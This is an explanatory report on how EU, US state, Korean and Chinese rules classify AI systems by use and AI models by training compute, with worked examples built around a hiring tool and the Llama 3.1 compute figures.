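# How AI oversight bodies classify the same AI system differently, and what follows

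## What do AI oversight bodies classify, and what depends on the label?

An AI classification scheme assigns an AI model, product, developer or computer chip to a category. The category determines what someone has to do, such as test the model, publish a safety plan, report accidents or apply for an export license. Governments in the European Union and the United States have written most of the current schemes since about 2022, and AI companies have written others for themselves. The schemes use different criteria, so one piece of technology can have several labels at once.

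Suppose a company trains a large language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A second company licenses the model, uses it to build software that ranks job applicants, and sells that software to employers in France. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, would look at the model and how much computation was used to train it. A French regulator would look at the ranking software and its purpose, because hiring is on the EU's list of sensitive uses. California officials would also look at the training computation, but their threshold is ten times the EU's, and they would then check the developer's revenue. The developer would test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. US export officials would already have looked at the chips in the data center and who was buying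 them. The AI Office could correctly classify the model as having "systemic risk" even though it is not a "frontier model" under California's rules, and the ranking software built on it could correctly be classified as a "high-risk system" in France.

### Models, systems and roles

An AI model is a trained network, a very long list of numbers (called weights or parameters) used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Running the model uses the numbers without changing them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After publication, the developer no longer controls who runs or alters them.

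An AI system is a product or service that runs one or more models. A model needs little added to become a system. In its answers to common questions about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), the European Commission counts agents as systems because they usually have some form of interface, and it expects them to contain a general-purpose model. The chatbot and the ranking software are therefore separate systems, even though they run the same model.

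Training compute is usually measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions, and training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26, while 100,000 such chips running at full efficiency would take about twelve days.

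EU law assigns duties by role. The European Commission's page on the AI Act's definitions, *Article 3*, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The recruitment-software firm is therefore a provider even though it did not train a model, the employer is a deployer, and a person who asks the chatbot for holiday ideas is neither.

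### Who can compel and who can only ask

The AI Office can compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Under a European Union implementing regulation, these providers must give the Commission access to their models for evaluation on request. That access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees, and the Commission may have the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, oversee most AI systems and can also compel providers to cooperate.

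The division of supervision between the AI Office and national authorities changed in 2026. Under the EU AI Act's amended *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for areas such as the administration of justice. If an independent firm sells the ranking software, a national authority supervises that firm. If the model's developer sells the same software, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority still supervises the employer who uses it. Most of this does not yet apply to hiring tools, because the European Union's amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties for them to December 2, 2027.

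In the United States, states hold some of the power to compel. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, carries civil penalties. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can forbid a sale or make the seller apply for a license.

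The federal body that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no such power over developers and works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release. By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The wider federal framework for testing is also voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that the White House had not published it. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research and testing body that also relies on developers' cooperation.

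Developers mostly set their own rules. Their safety frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In December 2026, some also promised the White House that they would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Such promises can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). If a company classifies its model as above one of its own thresholds, it can then be penalized for not applying the safeguards it promised.

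### Six features of a scheme

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. In AI oversight, that work is assigning duties, and six features are enough to describe any of the schemes. The table applies these features to the hiring tool under EU law and to its underlying model under California law.

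| Feature | EU high-risk category | California frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | An AI system | A model and its developer |
| What it measures | The purpose the provider intends | Training operations; the developer's yearly revenue |
| Where the line falls | At a list of products and sensitive uses, hiring among them | Above 10^26 operations; above $500 million for the heavier duties |
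| Who assigns the label | The provider, whose assessment a regulator can check | The developer |
| When | Before the system goes on the market | From the start of training; revenue counts for the previous calendar year |
| What duty follows | Requirements on the system and an assessment that it meets them | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework |

In both columns, the party that will bear the duties applies the label first, largely on its own evidence. The EU defines intended purpose as whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Outsiders can usually only estimate the number of training operations.

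A model can start below California's threshold for training computation and cross it after release, because California also counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on an existing model).

Bowker and Star also write that an ideal classification system would sort by one consistent principle, have categories that exclude one another, and have a place for everything. They had found no working system that met all three requirements and doubted that any could. AI rules depart from this ideal partly on purpose. For example, the EU lets its categories for models and systems overlap because a model's general abilities and a product's particular use are separate sources of harm.

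### Three strengths of incompatibility

Mismatches between schemes vary widely in seriousness. In the mildest case, only the labels differ. For example, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier-AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts around fifteen models between the two thresholds as of May 2026, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. This mismatch may be wasteful or leave a model uncovered, but anyone who knows how many operations the training took can tell how both schemes classify the model.

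The problem is worse when no rule derives one label from the other. Knowing that the ranking software is high-risk under EU law doesn't help a Californian official work out how many operations went into its model, or help the developer tell whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Bowker and Star describe a similar, longstanding problem in medicine, where the International Classification of Diseases uses terms for one group of lymphomas that are a compromise among several older schemes and do not always have an exact equivalent in them. Even schemes that sort the same kind of object can lack a translation. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) observed in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* that the EU and Colorado had both drawn up mandatory risk categories, but that there was no official crosswalk between them.

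In the most serious case, the duties conflict and a party cannot meet both. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model free of constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. In a hypothetical case where it demanded such access to Mythos while the directive applied, Anthropic could have obeyed one government only by defying the other, unless the Commission used evaluators who were US citizens. This conflict does not depend on how either government classifies Mythos, so adopting identical categories would not resolve it.

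Rules for frontier models probably rarely conflict outright. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and found four duties in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The sets differed on which models, companies and harms the duties should cover. If that is right, the label matters more than the details of the duties, because a developer that is covered faces much the same basic tasks almost anywhere. The comparison did not include hiring rules or chip controls, where the duties have much less in common.

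### Why regulators use stand-ins for risk

Regulators care about risk, which the AI Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Some industries regulate risk directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the Paris AI summit, reports that most participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of things that can go wrong. Some objected that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting the discussion for AI,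 but the numbers needed to set a threshold are still missing.

Regulators therefore use a proxy for risk. The European Commission acknowledges this, saying that the EU's compute threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, those that match or exceed the best capabilities seen so far. Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can plan and calculate it before the model exists. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. California's legislature evidently valued convenience too. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions and lists five considerations for it. Three concern how easily someone can find out the label: whether a developer can know it before training, how simple it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. None of the five concerns how well the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless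 ones.

Any such line will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should, and the legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why. A rule is a generalization that serves a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds (the rule is over-inclusive) and admits some reckless adults (it is under-inclusive). The alternative is to tell an official to "ensure safe driving" and judge each case, which gives the official far more power. Judith Wagner DeCew noted in a review of Schauer's book on the subject that he did not regard ill-fitting rules as defective. A poor fit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

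California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued that an earlier bill, SB 1047, was under-inclusive when he vetoed it in 2024. He said that small specialized models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the public would feel safer than it was. The choice of what to measure also determines whose harm counts. Bowker and Star hold that every category favors one point of view and silences another. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so the definition leaves out the harm done by hiring software that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

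Schauer also observed that a rule that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a minor exception, while using the sign to keep out bears and pigs looks more like making a new rule. EU law already provides for both kinds of correction. A provider whose system falls in a sensitive area but poses no significant risk can, under certain conditions, document that assessment and stay out of the high-risk category. The AI Office, but not a provider, can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. California left the second kind of correction to its legislature. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that covering them may require another law.

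## How do laws classify AI systems by use?

A use-based law classifies AI products by the job their makers sell them to do. The EU AI Act is the most detailed example. Lawyers apply it in a fixed order, first checking whether it bans the use. If it doesn't, they check whether the system is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, then whether its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses and, if so, whether the maker can claim an exemption. Separate transparency duties apply to systems that interact with people or generate content. If none of these rules covers a system, the Act imposes almost no duties.

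Suppose the vendor of the ranking software in the French hiring example also sells a version that only converts CVs into a common layout. Both products could run the same model and read the same documents, but they would fall into different categories.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and amended the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the new wording.

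### Banned uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial-recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Article 5 of the Act lists these as two separate prohibitions, and both apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

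Most of the older bans depend on what a system is for or what it does to people. The new ones also reach providers who never intended the harm. A provider breaks the ban by selling a general image generator if it can make such images in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards. Two generators can therefore have the same stated purpose, yet one can be illegal because its filters don't work. Purpose still matters for deployers, the people who use a system, because they break the ban only if they use it in order to make the material.

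Neither version of the hiring tool is on the banned list. If the vendor added software that read applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews, the tool would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

### Safety parts of regulated products

EU law already requires some products, including certain medical devices, to pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

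The 2026 amendment narrowed this category because lawmakers thought the old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it could be applied too widely. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance. However, Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that tunes a lift to save electricity would stay outside the category unless a bug in it could injure a passenger. Classifying such software therefore requires assessing the effects of a failure as well as the provider's stated purpose.

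Machinery is now treated separately. Most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Hiring software is not part of any such product, so the lawyer moves on to the list.

### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published this draft in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. The draft is not binding, and the software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission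 has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

The employment entry covers recruiting and selecting people, as well as decisions about promotion, dismissal and some kinds of task allocation. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes an example nearly identical to the ranking tool, in which software compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5" for a recruiter. The Commission classifies this software as high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk category, so adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a vendor's system.

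According to the same page, a tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a particular vacancy is not high-risk, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. The classification depends on who gets the result, even though the model may compare a CV with a job description in much the same way for an applicant as for an employer.

The provider of a system labelled high-risk must manage risks, check its training data, test the system, document it and design it for human oversight. The vendor of the ranking tool would assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list for which the Act involves outside assessors. An employer using the tool would have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is assessing them. A private employer would usually not have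 to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. That duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

### The exemption a provider can claim for itself

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

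The ranking tool meets none of them. Even if it did, it would still be high-risk, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work, and this includes scoring job applicants. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that this rule excludes a substantial proportion of HR software from the exemption.

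The CV formatter has a much better case for exemption. Under the Commission's draft, changing the format or presentation of data can be a narrow procedural task, and the Commission's employment page exempts a system that organizes information from CVs in a searchable database. The formatter would lose the exemption if it started ranking CVs or labeling parts of them "useful" or "less useful". It could also lose the exemption if the vendor built it into the ranking tool and their joint output materially influenced who got an interview, because the Commission would then treat the two as one high-risk system. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work together, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a decision into tasks that look harmless.

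A provider can claim the exemption without prior approval, but it must document its assessment before the product goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show regulators the documentation on request. The 2026 amendment reduced the information needed for registration but kept the duty to register.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 applies alongside the other categories. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. Deployers must, among other things, disclose deepfakes. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers with generative systems already on the market by then had until December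 2 to start marking their output.

If the ranking tool only sorts documents, Article 50 adds little. If it also interviews applicants by chat, the provider must make sure they know they are talking to a machine. The marking duty probably wouldn't apply to the formatter, because it doesn't cover standard editing that leaves the substance of a text unchanged. A version that rewrote each CV as a new summary would be less likely to be exempt.

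The Commission calls systems that none of these rules cover "minimal risk." Providers and business users of these systems must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act otherwise relies mostly on voluntary codes.

The Commission presents the outcome as a pyramid of four risk levels, one of them for transparency. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses only three, citing legal scholarship that does not treat transparency as a separate level. The hiring tool with a chat interview supports the three-level count, since it would be both high-risk and subject to transparency duties.

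| Step | Tool that ranks applicants | Tool that formats CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Banned use (Article 5) | No, unless it adds something like emotion recognition | No |
| Regulated product (Article 6(1)) | No | No |
| Listed use (Annex III) | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | Unavailable, because it profiles people | Probably available |
| Transparency (Article 50) | If it talks to applicants | Probably not |
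| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |

### When a customer turns a chatbot into a hiring tool

A general chatbot has no single purpose, so its category depends heavily on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's draft counts high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose if the sales materials and terms present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently rule those uses out. The chatbot is then high-risk from the start, and its provider has the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Terms of service that forbid use in hiring don't prevent this if the advertising shows a recruiter choosing candidates with the chatbot.

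Now suppose the provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, and an employer sets up the chatbot to score applicants anyway. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, because it changed the system's intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk. The chatbot company is no longer the provider of that particular system. Under the same article, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, also takes on the provider's duties. The developer of the general-purpose model inside the chatbot is still bound by the separate rules for such models.

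Normally the original provider must help the new one by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion keeps the chatbot company's product out of the high-risk category and also lets the company refuse to help an employer who probably knows far less about the system.

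Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It isn't clear how much this would help an employer who had ignored the chatbot company's restrictions, or when ordinary use becomes a change of purpose. A manager who pastes two CVs into a chatbot and asks which is better has used it for hiring, but may not have "modified" anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

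### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

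According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the two postponements were due to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Without the postponements, companies would have had to comply before it was clear what compliance involved.

A high-risk system that is already lawfully on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The recitals apply this exemption to a whole type and model, so if one copy is sold before the deadline, identical copies sold later are exempt too. A vendor that sells the ranking tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it might not have to comply for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Vendors update commercial software constantly, so much will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

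### Use categories in Colorado, South Korea and China

Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024, classified AI systems by the decisions they affected. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision", or was a substantial factor in making one, about matters such as employment, education, lending, housing, insurance or health care. The ranking tool fits that definition. The law also excluded narrow procedural tasks, so the formatter probably would not have counted as high-risk. The legislature has since revisited the law.

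The two lists differ on housing. Software that ranks applicants for a private rental apartment by their references and past tenancies could be high-risk under the Colorado statute. The EU's entries for essential services cover public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, but not ranking tenants for a private landlord. A tool that also scored applicants' credit could be high-risk under the creditworthiness entry.

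South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the term "high-impact AI" for systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring and loan screening. In education, the act lists the evaluation of pupils up to secondary school, whereas the EU also covers universities. Software that grades university exams is therefore high-risk in the EU but not specifically listed in Korea. A Korean company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, while a provider in the EU has to decide for itself and defend the decision later.

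China regulates types of online service, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A public chatbot with no high-risk purpose can therefore face a security assessment in China, while the EU's rules for AI systems may require only transparency measures. Conversely, a generative hiring tool that a company uses only internally is high-risk in the EU but falls outside the Chinese measures.

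### Fixed lists and unmeasured risk

Critics object that the EU fixes its list of high-risk uses in advance. The Commission can add a use without new legislation, but only if it falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It could probably add tenant ranking under essential services. An AI companion app for lonely adults fits none of the areas, so making it high-risk would take an amendment by the Parliament and the member states.

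Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission guidelines they examined. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure for that level. Even the probability of harm, which is half of the Act's definition of risk, is ambiguous. The provider of a hiring tool could estimate the chance of wrongly rejecting one qualified applicant or the chance of rejecting women more often than men over a year, and get very different answers. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies left to choose their own method could engage in "risk hacking" by picking the calculation that puts their product in a lower category.

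The Commission's draft guidelines leave less room for this than critics suggest. To claim the exemption, a provider must show that its system's task meets one of the four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly, rather than calculate the system's risk. However, a system can qualify even though the Commission concedes that some risk may remain, and a provider can still describe its product's task favorably.

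The best argument for fixed categories is legal certainty. A vendor can know before writing any code that software for ranking job applicants will be classified as high-risk, and the classification should be the same in France and Poland. A numerical risk limit would require evidence about how often hiring tools cause harm, and the vendor would have to wait for a test result to know how its software is classified.

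That certainty is an advantage in a clear case such as this one. There is less certainty at the edges of the categories; the Commission's draft chapter on the eight areas alone is more than 140 pages long.

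## How do laws classify AI models by training compute?

Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states classify general-purpose AI models by training compute because these models, unlike hiring software, have no fixed use to classify them by. The EU sets thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition per parameter) and about 4P more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the training data contains D tokens, the total C is roughly:

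C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

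Epoch AI lists the same figure. Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU's upper threshold but well under half the American one.

A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would need about 70 days to match Llama's total.

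The word "dense" matters because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. A calculation using the smaller number and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's upper threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

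The Commission's general rule is that providers must count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps only the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. In distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a "parent" model, the computation used to train the parent doesn't count either.

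The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### The two European thresholds

The lower threshold helps determine whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act defines the term by the range of tasks a model can perform and gives no number, so the Commission set a compute threshold in its guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's recitals.

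This threshold is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the AI Office and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation duties don't apply to free and open-source models unless they have systemic risk.

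Article 51 of the Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act classifies it as having systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it is open-source.

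The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A company planning a run the size of Llama's would usually have to notify the Commission before it had a finished model to test.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them, according to the National Law Review. Providers of models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

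### Exceptions in both directions

A provider can contest the systemic-risk label when it notifies the European Commission. For example, a company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is far behind the most advanced models. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. This argument should get easier to make if the threshold stays fixed while the leading models improve.

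The company has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while it contests the label. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small model built into a lot of business software could therefore be a candidate, but the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact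 equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Finally, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it "must" adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

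### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often adapt a model that someone else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

Few companies come close to that threshold. Suppose the vendor of the applicant-ranking tool fine-tunes Llama on a billion tokens of CVs, which would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A third of Llama's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so the vendor would need more than five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The vendor would still be the provider of a high-risk *system*, because that category depends on how the system is used.

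If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know its training compute and can't estimate it, the guideline sets the threshold at a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model of Llama's size, a company that lacked the figure would therefore become a provider after about a quarter of the computation allowed to a company that had it. This strange result will arise mostly with closed models, whose developers tend to keep the figure secret.

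A modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### The American threshold

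The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time, and argues that the figure has no strong technical basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

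California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a model above the law's compute threshold, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, stating its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that under the comparable EU duty, developers disclose information to regulators rather than to the public. All frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must write and follow a safety framework and include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports.

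As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered some distilled models. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced these tests with California's definitions.

The two tests would treat a well-funded startup differently. Suppose a company raises $2 billion, spends $300 million on computation for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and has almost no customers. New York's original test would have covered it because of the training cost. Under the amended law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so the most demanding duties don't apply until its revenue passes the threshold. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a model's ability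 to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027 as the start date of New York's law, but that summary predates the signed amendments. Davis Polk, writing about the final version, confirms the January date.

Illinois adopted the same definition of a frontier model in SB 315. CSIS reports that Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. Both states had considered making evaluation mandatory but dropped the idea. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act uses the same definition, according to Maldonado.

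| Training compute | Category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23, with output such as text or images | General-purpose AI model (EU, as a guide) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Above 10^25 | Model with systemic risk (EU, as a presumption) | The above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Above 10^26 | Frontier model (California) | Transparency report, incident reports |
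| Above 10^26, and developer revenue above $500 million | Frontier model from a large frontier developer (California) | The above, plus a safety framework and published results of risk assessments |

### How many models cross each line

Public counts of models above compute thresholds come mostly from Epoch AI. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list, which runs through mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Two of those were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

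Epoch's data for May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 and, by CSIS's count, roughly fifteen between the two thresholds. The earlier list had 31 models in that range. A model's training compute doesn't shrink after release, so the true number can't have halved. The later count probably left out or revised some of the less certain estimates.

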